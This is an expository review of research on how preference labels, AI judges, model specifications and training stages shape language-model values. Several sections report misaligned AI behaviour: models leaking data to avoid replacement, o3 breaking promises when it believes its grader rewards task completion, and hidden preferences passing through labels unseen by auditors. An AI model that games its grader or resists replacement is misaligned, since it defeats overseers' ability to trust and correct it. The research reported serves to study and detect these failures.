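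Unlike the 2022 list, the Spec also sets an order of priority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), an updated chain of command sets out which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts between them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes its levels. Instructions at the highest level can come only from the Spec itself, users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weak defaults that context alone can override. A judge following such an order would have less freedom in weighing principles than one working from a flat list.

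The order settles less when the conflict is between values. In the loan example, care and harm minimisation could favour different responses, as manner and legality did. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers". If every value favours the same response, the example doesn't show which value should take priority when they conflict.

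Some of the revised text addresses the limits of choices made on the spot. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead bring up information or consequences that might change the user's mind, and leave the decision to them. A new subsection explains how to use evidence from conversations and memories, and Mowshowitz notes that it tells the model not to generalise too far from them. A label that records only which of two responses won can't show whether the winner followed this guidance or merely pleased the judge.

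OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that this removed "love humanity" and "be curious", which he regards as values. The disagreement affects how to interpret labels. When an AI judge picks the warmer of two responses, its choice may endorse a style or a value, depending on where the document draws the line between them.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. An appeal to character covers situations that no rule anticipates, but it also leaves more for the judge to decide. The judge has to work out, for example, what a person of good character would say to someone tempted to lie on a loan application.

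A developer can publish a target before its models meet it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec. The company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the Spec's principles.

### Can a judge pass on a preference that no principle mentions?

A judge may also have preferences unrelated to its task. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels can transmit such a preference when the responses contain no trace of it that a reader would notice. The experiment used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, one as the student and the other as the judge.

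1. The student received prompts that asked it to continue a list of numbers. It had no special instructions, and it wrote five continuations of each list.
2. The researchers gave the judge a system prompt telling it that it loved a particular animal, such as cats. They measured how likely each continuation was under this prompt and under a neutral one.
3. The continuation whose probability the cat prompt raised most became the chosen response, and the one it raised least became the rejected response.
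4. The student trained on these pairs, either with DPO or by imitating the chosen responses.
5. The researchers then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 differently worded multiple-choice questions, and measured the probability it gave to each of five animals.

As checks, a control student trained on pairs selected with the neutral prompt alone, and another student trained on the original pairs with every label reversed. If the labels carry the preference, reversing them should make the student less likely to favor the animal.

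The table shows the results for DPO, in points on the study's measure of preference for the animal.

| Judge's favourite animal | Original labels compared with the control | Reversed labels compared with the control | Gap between original and reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

For cats and lions, the student moved towards the judge's favourite with the original labels and away from it with the reversed ones. Students that only imitated the chosen number lists moved much less, with gaps of 1.2 to 2.3 points. The reversed labels are the more convincing check because the students trained on the original and reversed labels saw the same numbers, and only the direction of the choice differed.

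A plausible explanation is that the student and the judge share the same network. The cat prompt makes certain number lists slightly more likely, and training the student to favour those lists may move its weights in a direction that also favours cats. Magistrali and colleagues leave the mechanism open. They chose identical models because Cloud and colleagues had found stronger effects that way in a 2025 study of models passing on traits through number lists they wrote.

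The evidence has several weaknesses. The effect nearly vanished for pandas. The published margins of error reflect the number of questions, not how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. The abstract reports that the effect can grow over successive rounds of training. It did for students that imitated the chosen lists, but a second round of DPO shrank the gaps to 8.2 points for cats, 9.6 for lions and 0.2 for pandas.

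The judge selected both the best and the worst of five continuations, which allows 20 possible outcomes for each prompt, or about 4.3 bits. Magistrali and colleagues understate the judge's influence when they describe the channel as a single bit, or one yes-or-no choice, per comparison.

The most important limit is that the judge never compared two responses in the ordinary way. The researchers calculated its favourites from how much the animal prompt changed the probability of every token. In a further experiment, they showed the judge two continuations, asked which better reflected its "inner preferences", and read the answer from the probabilities of its first token. When the judge had only the animal prompt, the effect largely disappeared or reversed. The student trained on the original labels preferred the target animal more strongly than the student trained on reversed labels in 0%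 of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge trained to favour the animal did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

Bai and colleagues' judge was much more like the one in this second experiment, since it saw both responses and answered (A) or (B). The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary constitutional labels transmit unrelated preferences, but better evidence that they could under some selection methods and that reading the pairs wouldn't reveal it. An auditor who checked all the number lists against a constitution would find no broken principle and no mention of a cat.

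## When the choices fit several values, which one does the model learn?

If a set of choices fits several values equally well, the model's existing tendencies determine which one it learns. Those tendencies come mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In several experiments, models with different starting points learned different values from the same examples.

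### Values and surface features in a prompt

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that first ties a value to a surface feature and then separates them. The 11 values include justice, tradition and avoiding harm. The 20 surface features are matters of taste, such as whether an AI addresses people formally.

In one item, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. In the examples, the user always picks a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over one that corrects its past errors and always works the same way. The test question swaps the surface features, so one tool avoids harm but always works the same way, and the other corrects its errors and adapts. The model's prediction of the user's choice shows whether it is following the value (avoiding harm) or the surface feature (adapting to users).

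Each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 such examples, followed by one test question. The models' weights did not change, so the benchmark measures what an already trained model infers about a user, not what preference training would teach it.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the deeper value in 30% of cases on average, and all nine did so less than half the time. In follow-up tests, the researchers told the models to follow the deeper value, or asked them to reason step by step before answering.

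| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the deeper value | Asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |

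Explicit instruction raised the average only to 33%, and reasoning lowered it to 25%, apparently because the models' reasoning often focused on the surface features. Larger models did slightly worse overall, though the larger model did better in two of the five within-family comparisons. The newest of these models dates from April 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

### Is it a mistake to follow the surface feature?

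With the ordinary prompt, the examples can't show which value explains the choices. Suppose a model initially treats adaptability as twice as likely as avoidance of harm to explain a user's software choices. Both explanations fit every example equally well, so the odds are still two to one after 40 examples. A model that answered in proportion to those odds would follow avoidance of harm a third of the time, and one that always chose the more likely explanation would never follow it.

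The results fit this account. The models followed the value 31% of the time with 5 examples and 30% with 20 or 40. More examples didn't help because they were all of the same kind, as in the two-feature calculation with correctness and bullet points.

The value may also not be the better guess, since many people would choose a contract tool because it adapts to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values don't always guide choices, and they suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw percentages. When they checked their items with people, participants predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of trials. But those participants had been told which value the user preferred, so the check doesn't show what people would infer from the examples alone.

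When the prompt explicitly tells a model to go by the deeper value, following the surface feature is a mistake, and the models still made it about two-thirds of the time. They accurately matched values to options when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have trouble working out which value the user's choices have in common. The wording may make this harder, since both options in the contract item begin with how the tool adapts and mention the value only afterwards.

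Even a reasonable guess can do harm if it is wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. An assistant that concludes the patient prefers family doctors could steer them away from a specialist who explains things well. A sensible assistant would ask the patient what mattered, but models in the benchmark could answer only "Option A" or "Option B".

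### The same pairs on different base models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained models on preference pairs and examined two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family".

They first tested ten public reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. For questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

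Llama-based reward models favor agency only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. The ten highest-scoring tokens in Llama-based models included, on average, 3.7 communion tokens and 2.3 agency tokens. In Gemma-based models, the top ten included five communion tokens and no agency tokens.

The difference was already present before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to each one-word answer. They used a version of DPO's implicit reward, the log of the ratio between two models' probabilities. The plain log ratio exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities:

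score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the score is 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, the log ratio is five times as large, but the score is only about 0.000003. Of more than 85,000 tokens both models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second-lowest. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models the researchers tried.

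They then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the two reward models' scores became more similar. Gemma's began scoring words like "choice" higher, and Llama's began scoring "families" higher. But the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Across runs of different sizes, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

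That threshold may not apply elsewhere. Reward models built on the Qwen model family leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did, and a gap with both the Llama and Gemma reward models remained after training on 100,000 pairs. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that developer's training method preserves more of the original language model.

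The model's initial ranking of love and freedom probably persists because few preference pairs have anything to do with either. A choice between two recipes or two pieces of code fits either ranking, so it does little to change the one the model started with. The two-feature calculation started both weights at zero, but real reward models start out scoring some values higher than others, and those differences remain where the pairs are uninformative.

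The experiments are narrow because they tested one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, which are unlike most of what an assistant writes. They also measured reward models' scores, not the behaviour of assistants trained on those scores. Even so, they show that two developers could use the same labels and end up rewarding different values.

### Explaining the examples in advance

If what a model learns from ambiguous examples depends on its starting point, developers can try to change that starting point. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model is trained on synthetic documents that discuss a specification of how it should behave and the reasons for it.

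In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One attributed the preferences to valuing affordable, accessible things, and the other to valuing things associated with American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant said, for example, that it preferred cream cheese to Brie.

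The two copies generalized differently from the cheese chats. The first came to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and then on general instructions instead of the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the chats strengthened whichever value the documents had prepared a copy to learn.

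The cheese experiment used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate responses that stated a preference, with no rejected responses. These responses are ambiguous in the same way as a preference pair, since a label for cream cheese over Brie would also fit thrift, patriotism or a taste for mild cheese. This similarity and Christian and colleagues' results make it plausible that earlier training on documents would also affect what a model learns from pairs, but the cheese experiment didn't test that.

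Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. They put models in charge of a company's email, which contained information that the models might be replaced. The models could take harmful actions to prevent this, such as leaking data. The specification included an explanation of how fear of termination can distort judgment. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no email or tools.

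| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Imitation of good responses, including their reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then imitation | 5% | 7% |

The advantage shrank with more fine-tuning. On Qwen3-32B, imitation that included reasoning eventually did about as well without the documents as with them, and both brought harmful actions close to zero.

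The content of the specification mattered too. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions, as Qwen2.5-32B did in 20% of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Bare rules, like choices, can fit several purposes, and the explanations exclude some of those purposes.

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. Imitation training improved behaviour on all their safety tests, and the documents improved it further on most of them. But the team worked for many weeks without getting good results from the documents, which often damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions of the model could also list the desired traits but did not show them in conversation.

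One of their failures shows how easily a model learns a surface pattern instead of a value. To teach "appropriate agency", they wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Nearly every example contained a vague request, so "ask when the request is vague" and "always ask" fitted them equally well. In the debt example, rewarding the model for asking about the interest rate could also teach it to always ask, unless the data included cases where it should simply answer.

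The team also replaced imitation with a bounded variant of DPO, which is closer to preference training. The rejected responses came from a model whose instructions didn't include the desired trait. The results were sometimes slightly better than with imitation, but the training was harder to keep stable.

### Why OpenAI found little effect

OpenAI's March 2026 paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports mostly negative results from a related method. The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents in which fictional AIs chose the right action, a second on documents in which the AIs chose the wrong one, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training.

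On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs first. On more realistic chat tests, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy, so documents about bad AIs seemed to help as much as documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment more salient, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. On tests with tools and longer tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

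The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussion of a specification and the reasons for it | Stories, articles and lectures about AIs choosing well or badly |
| Amount of document training | 41 million tokens in the email experiments | About 340 million tokens |
| Training that followed | Imitation of responses that fit the specification | Reasoning training in mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training |
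| Model | Open models with 8 or 32 billion parameters | A model about the size of o4-mini |

The third row probably matters most. In the cheese experiment, the documents explained the fine-tuning examples that followed, so fine-tuning reinforced one of the explanations. OpenAI's mathematics and coding tasks contained no examples of the behaviour in the stories, so the stories had nothing to explain. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone had far less effect than documents followed by matching examples.

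The results are therefore compatible, but they leave open whether the method would keep its advantage under the extensive reinforcement learning that leading models now receive. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and they say it might not. OpenAI lists training on knowledge of a model's specification among the variants it has yet to try.

### A rule that fits every label

The rule "do what the grader approves" fits any set of labels perfectly, whether the grader is a human rater, an AI judge, a reward model or an automated test. A model following this rule would be honest if the grader favors honesty, but it would also use bullet points if the grader is biased toward them.

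Extra data can't rule out that the model learned to choose whatever the grader approves of. New pairs can separate correctness from bullet points, but they can't separate correctness from the grader's approval, because the grader labels them too. If developers find a bad label and correct it, the approval rule fits the corrected label as well.

Researchers call a model that follows this rule a reward-seeker. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, a model might consider cheating on a coding test but decide against it because the grader would probably notice. This model is seeking reward without hacking. It behaves exactly as the developers wanted, so they can't infer its motive from its score.

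Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect such a motive by changing what the model believes about its grader:

1. They take two copies of a model.
2. They train one copy on synthetic documents saying that the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences.
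3. They give both copies a coding task that the model can complete only by breaking an explicit promise.
4. They compare how often each copy breaks it.

After reading the first set of documents, a model that cares what its developers want should break the promise less often, while a reward-seeker should break it more often. The researchers used documents because a capable model may treat a grader's preference as a test if it is stated in the prompt. In one case, a model sided with the user on the grounds that graders would reward that.

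They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities but not safety. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the rates for the two sets of documents grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than either rate alone, because both sets discuss honesty and may have made the model more honest in general. In the early version, both sets lowered the rate well below its previous level.

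Results on trivial matters of coding style were similar. Across 14 coding evaluations, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, such as for double quotes, over those of users or developers. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties who were not graders, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader by 33 points on average, while a version of it deliberately trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86.

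This is strong evidence that the late o3 version was sensitive to what it believed its grader wanted, but it doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or its training.

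### Why might training favour this rule?

Fitting every label isn't enough to make a rule spread, because a model that really values honesty can earn the same score as one that only wants approval. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how traits spread in reinforcement learning with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a simplified form, one small training step changes how common a trait is by about

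η × Cov(advantage, trait)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if responses with the trait tend to have higher advantages, and η is again the step size. Suppose half of a policy's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and these have an average advantage of 0.2, while the rest average −0.2. The covariance is 0.1, so with η = 0.1 the share rises from 50% to 51%. If both groups have the same average advantage, the covariance is zero and the share stays the same. In tests with GRPO, Soubki and colleagues found that their equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

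Reasoning about the grader has two possible advantages over honestly attempting the task. It earns a higher score whenever the grader makes mistakes that a model can exploit, and it applies to every task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts, because more situations reinforce it. If a training run has 100 kinds of task and honesty affects the score in only five, all 100 can still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

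A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* supports this argument. In this model, reasoning about reward can be very rare at first and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

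The toy model's prediction is a problem for developers because they usually deal with confounded features by making the training tasks more varied. Tasks that separate honesty from bullet points make it harder for a model to succeed by using bullet points, but they may also make it more useful for the model to learn what graders like in general.

### Does this apply to preference pairs?

No set of preference labels can distinguish a value from the wish to satisfy whoever applied the labels. This logical point applies fully, but the measurements are harder to transfer, and how far they transfer depends on the training method.

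A reward model's job is to predict what raters approve, so learning this rule isn't a failure. The concern is that the policy might learn it. When a policy trains by reinforcement learning against a reward model, the Price equation applies just as it does with automated tests, because it holds for scores from any source. Basic DPO gives a habit of reasoning about graders less opportunity to develop, since the policy writes no new responses during training. The habit would have to come from the responses in the pairs or as a side effect of training on them, and most preference pairs contain only finished answers, with no reasoning about graders to imitate.

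The kind of task probably also matters. A coding task may contain test files or other traces of the grader, while a question about credit-card debt has none. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in tasks like those in its reinforcement learning, but rely on simpler habits that tend to satisfy users in ordinary chat.

Sycophancy could be one of those habits, so a sycophantic model isn't necessarily a reward-seeker. If the user in the debt example proposes buying shares and the model praises the plan, it may be repeating a pattern that raters used to like, without representing any rater. Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to tell the difference, by training one copy of the model on documents saying that raters now prefer blunt disagreement and another on documents saying that they prefer agreement. A reward-seeker's praise would depend on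 the documents it was trained on, while a model with a fixed habit of agreeing would praise the plan either way.

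## Does training on one preference change a model's other values?

Training a model to follow one value usually shifts others too. In one large experiment with preference pairs that clearly favoured a single value, the model's other values shifted about half as much, on average, as the target value. Ordinary preference data tends to have smaller effects on political opinions, but it can still change how readily a model refuses requests.

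### How far do other values move?

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding and respecting the user's chosen approach. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned four open base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on general instructions. They first removed every example that touched on any of the 66 values.
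2. A judge model read about 335,000 pairs from six public preference datasets and decided, for each value, which response followed it better, if either did.
3. For each of 49 values, the researchers collected 4,000 pairs with a clear difference on that value. The response that followed the value better counted as chosen, whichever one the original rater had picked.
4. They trained a separate copy of each model on each set of pairs with DPO, which produced 196 copies.
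5. They tested the copies on scenarios in which two of the 66 values called for different actions. A judge scored how well the replies followed each value, from 0 to 1.

The transfer score compares a copy's adherence to a value with its adherence before DPO. If adherence rises from a to a′, the score is (a′ − a) / (1 − a), the share of the remaining gap that training closed. If adherence falls, the score is (a′ − a) / a, the share of the original adherence that training removed, with a minus sign. Suppose a model's adherence to "avoid padding" is 0.6. If training on honest feedback raises it to 0.7, the transfer score is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If training lowers it to 0.45, the score is −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

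For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on the trained value was 0.33. On the other values, the average absolute score was 0.18 and the lowest score was −0.79. Plain adherence to the trained value rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Plain adherence to the other values rose or fell by an average of 10 points, and the largest fall was 70 points.

The test itself produces some of the negative transfer, because each scenario sets two values against each other and a reply that favours one usually counts against the other. Random variation can't explain the overall pattern, which was nearly the same in all four models. When the researchers ranked the transfer scores, the rankings from any two models had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order.

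This agreement is compatible with the finding of Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit different values from different base models. Liu and colleagues measured changes from each model's own starting point, and two models can start with different values and still move in the same direction.

Transfer can also appear because values are confounded in the pairs, as accuracy and warmth are in the debt pair, without the model generalising from one value to another. Liu and colleagues used each pair for only one value, but the responses in a pair still differ in other ways. When they instead used SFT on newly written examples of each value, the transfer pattern had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 with the pattern from DPO on the same model. At least part of the pattern therefore doesn't depend on the particular pairs.

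### Which values change together?

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, identify specific side effects of training a model on one value. They selected pairs in which exactly one response expressed a given value, and marked that response as preferred even if raters had rejected it. They then trained eight open models with DPO, making a separate version for each of 15 values. The table shows some of the results.

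| Trained value | Other changes |
|---|---|
| Creativity | More emphasis on innovation; fewer refusals of harmful requests |
| Justice | More emphasis on fairness |
| Honesty | More emphasis on respect and transparency; more refusals of harmful requests |
| Empathy | More emphasis on understanding; more refusals of harmful requests |
| Deception or violence | Fewer refusals of harmful requests |
| All 15 values | More expressions of empathy and more validation of the user |

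Training for creativity reduced refusals even more than training for deception or violence did. The last row matters for the debt example because a developer who trains a model to be fair or creative could also make it more likely to validate the user's plan to buy shares.

These results don't isolate the effect of training, because the models also had a system prompt telling them to express the intended value. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, that value appeared in 2.8% of responses with neither training nor the prompt, 4.5% with training alone, 42.9% with the prompt alone and 48.8% with both. The prompt may therefore have caused most of the side effects in instruction-tuned models.

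Training mattered more in base models, where the prompt had little effect. In the Mistral base model, the prompt alone raised the figure from 1.6% to 1.9%, while training alone raised it to 10.5%.

### Why descriptions barely predict transfer

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict transfer before training. They first tested whether values with similar descriptions affected each other more, using an embedding model to measure similarity. The correlation between similarity and transfer was only 0.05, so the descriptions were almost useless for prediction.

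A method based on the model's internal activity reached 0.45. The base model writes some replies that support a value and others that oppose it. The researchers average the model's internal state over each group and subtract one average from the other to get a persona vector. Two values count as similar if their persona vectors point in similar directions.

Descriptions can mislead because they reflect a value's subject more than its effect on a reply. Two of the 66 values, asking necessary clarifying questions before starting a task and proceeding without unnecessary ones, have similarly worded descriptions. But in the debt example, the first favours checking the 22% figure and the second may favour answering straight away. Avoiding a preachy tone and giving substantive medical guidance sound unrelated, yet both may favour a direct answer over a string of warnings.

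A text-embedding model with no access to the trained model's internal states predicted transfer much better from replies supporting and opposing a value than from descriptions of it. Persona vectors predicted transfer better still, but their correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. A similarity score is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. This asymmetry explains only part of the shortfall, since a symmetric score could still reach a correlation of 0.89.

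Persona vectors may also help developers decide which values to train together. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model's next reply followed the value again. Models recovered more often when the values in their training set had more similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions did not reliably predict recovery.

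### Does training on truth create a political lean?

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that reward models can acquire a political lean without training on political pairs. They trained reward models to score true answers or statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and simple facts written by language models. They used three sizes of starting model, which gave 12 combinations of dataset and model size.

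The researchers then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to be similar in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements had the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

They made two checks for simple explanations:

- **Political content.** A keyword search followed by manual review found that about 2% of one dataset was political, and less than 1% of the others. The researchers removed this material before training the models.
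- **Style.** False statements and right-leaning statements might share some wording, such as more uses of "not". The researchers therefore trained a simple model that sees only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean for the facts written by language models, but its results did not match those of the full models for the other three datasets.

Style may therefore explain the lean in one dataset, but the cause in the other three is unclear. Left-leaning statements scored higher on climate, energy and labour unions, but the lean was weaker or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. On climate, the reward models may have favoured statements closer to the scientific evidence, but that explanation fits labour unions less well.

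The lean could also come from pretraining. Christian and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they did not test political statements or truthfulness data. Fulay and colleagues found that three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data also favoured left-leaning statements, so the lean isn't specific to truthfulness training.

Researchers could test the role of truthfulness by training the same models on the same pairs with the labels reversed. If the models' political lean stayed the same, learning to favour truth couldn't be its cause. The existing results are good evidence that reward models can have a political lean without being trained on political pairs, but weaker evidence that training on truth produces one.

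### When preference training changes little

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT sets most of a model's values and that ordinary preference training rarely changes them. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and climate action. For each response, GPT-4o estimated the probability of three stances toward the topic: support, opposition and neutrality. They define a value drift as a change in the average probability of a stance.

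Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could change stances quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. The datasets differed in the same way. Among examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

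The researchers then continued training with three preference methods: PPO with a reward model, DPO, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with the starting model. On UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive stance changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

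Bhatia and colleagues' description of such drifts as minimal understates the change on climate action, where PPO and SimPO moved the model further than SFT on Alpaca had moved it on immigration.

They attribute the small drifts to a narrow value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected responses express similar values. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two responses in most pairs took almost the same stance. To test this explanation, they had a language model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting responses as chosen in one version of the data and the opposing responses as chosen in the other.

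The next table shows the change in the favoured stance on immigration for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, again in percentage points.

| SFT data | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Alpaca | Support | +7 | +28 | +6 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +37 | +26 | −2 |

A wide value gap can therefore change a model's stance a great deal, but the result depends on the method and the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned during SFT, which they attribute to its penalty on drift. In the last row, however, PPO moved the Alpaca model further than DPO did, so this is not a general rule. The Alpaca figures may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical drift figures for a Qwen model, which suggests a copying error.

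The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithms, because DPO's learning rate, or step size, was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Each rate followed common practice for its method, but DPO's larger steps could account for part of its stronger effect.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Liu and colleagues found that preference training changed many values, while Bhatia and colleagues found that it usually changed few. The results differ partly because the two studies define values differently. Two ordinary responses about a recipe take no stance on immigration, but one may contain more padding or unnecessary warnings. In Liu and colleagues' data, 82% of pairs differed clearly on at least one of the 66 values.

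A pair counts toward the 82% if it differs clearly on at least one of the 66 values, so the figure can be high even if few pairs differ on any particular value. If the values were independent, a 2.6% chance of a clear difference on each would be enough to produce it.

The direction of the labels matters too. Arora and colleagues counted how often the response expressing a value won under the original labels, before they reversed any.

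| Value | Pairs in which only one response expressed it | How often that response was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 66,509 | 47% |
| Honesty | 31,483 | 45% |
| Creativity | 30,779 | 51% |
| Justice | 3,590 | 52% |
| Deception | 1,780 | 38% |

For the first four values, the original preference labels favour each value about as often as they oppose it, so their effects on it should largely cancel out. Reversing the labels that oppose a value makes every pair push the model towards that value. This is probably one reason training on selected pairs has larger effects than training on a whole dataset. Errors in identifying the values may exaggerate the balance, though, because a model decided which responses expressed them. When people checked a sample of the responses it had marked as empathetic, they agreed in only 38% of cases.

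Cancellation is not guaranteed in practice. In *Where do LLM values come from?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) tracked 265 values through the training of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published data for every stage. The values changed most during SFT and DPO. Safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness, became more prominent during SFT and less prominent during DPO. These results are direct evidence that preference training can change a model's values.

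Many of these changes may reflect a single tendency, such as answering directly instead of refusing. In Sun and colleagues' test, the response that best expressed a safety-related value was often a refusal, so a model that refused less would score lower on many values at once. When they rewrote the test to avoid refusals, scores on safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together, though less strongly. The same tendency could also explain some of the transfer that Liu and colleagues measured, since many of their 66 values discourage unnecessary refusals and caveats.

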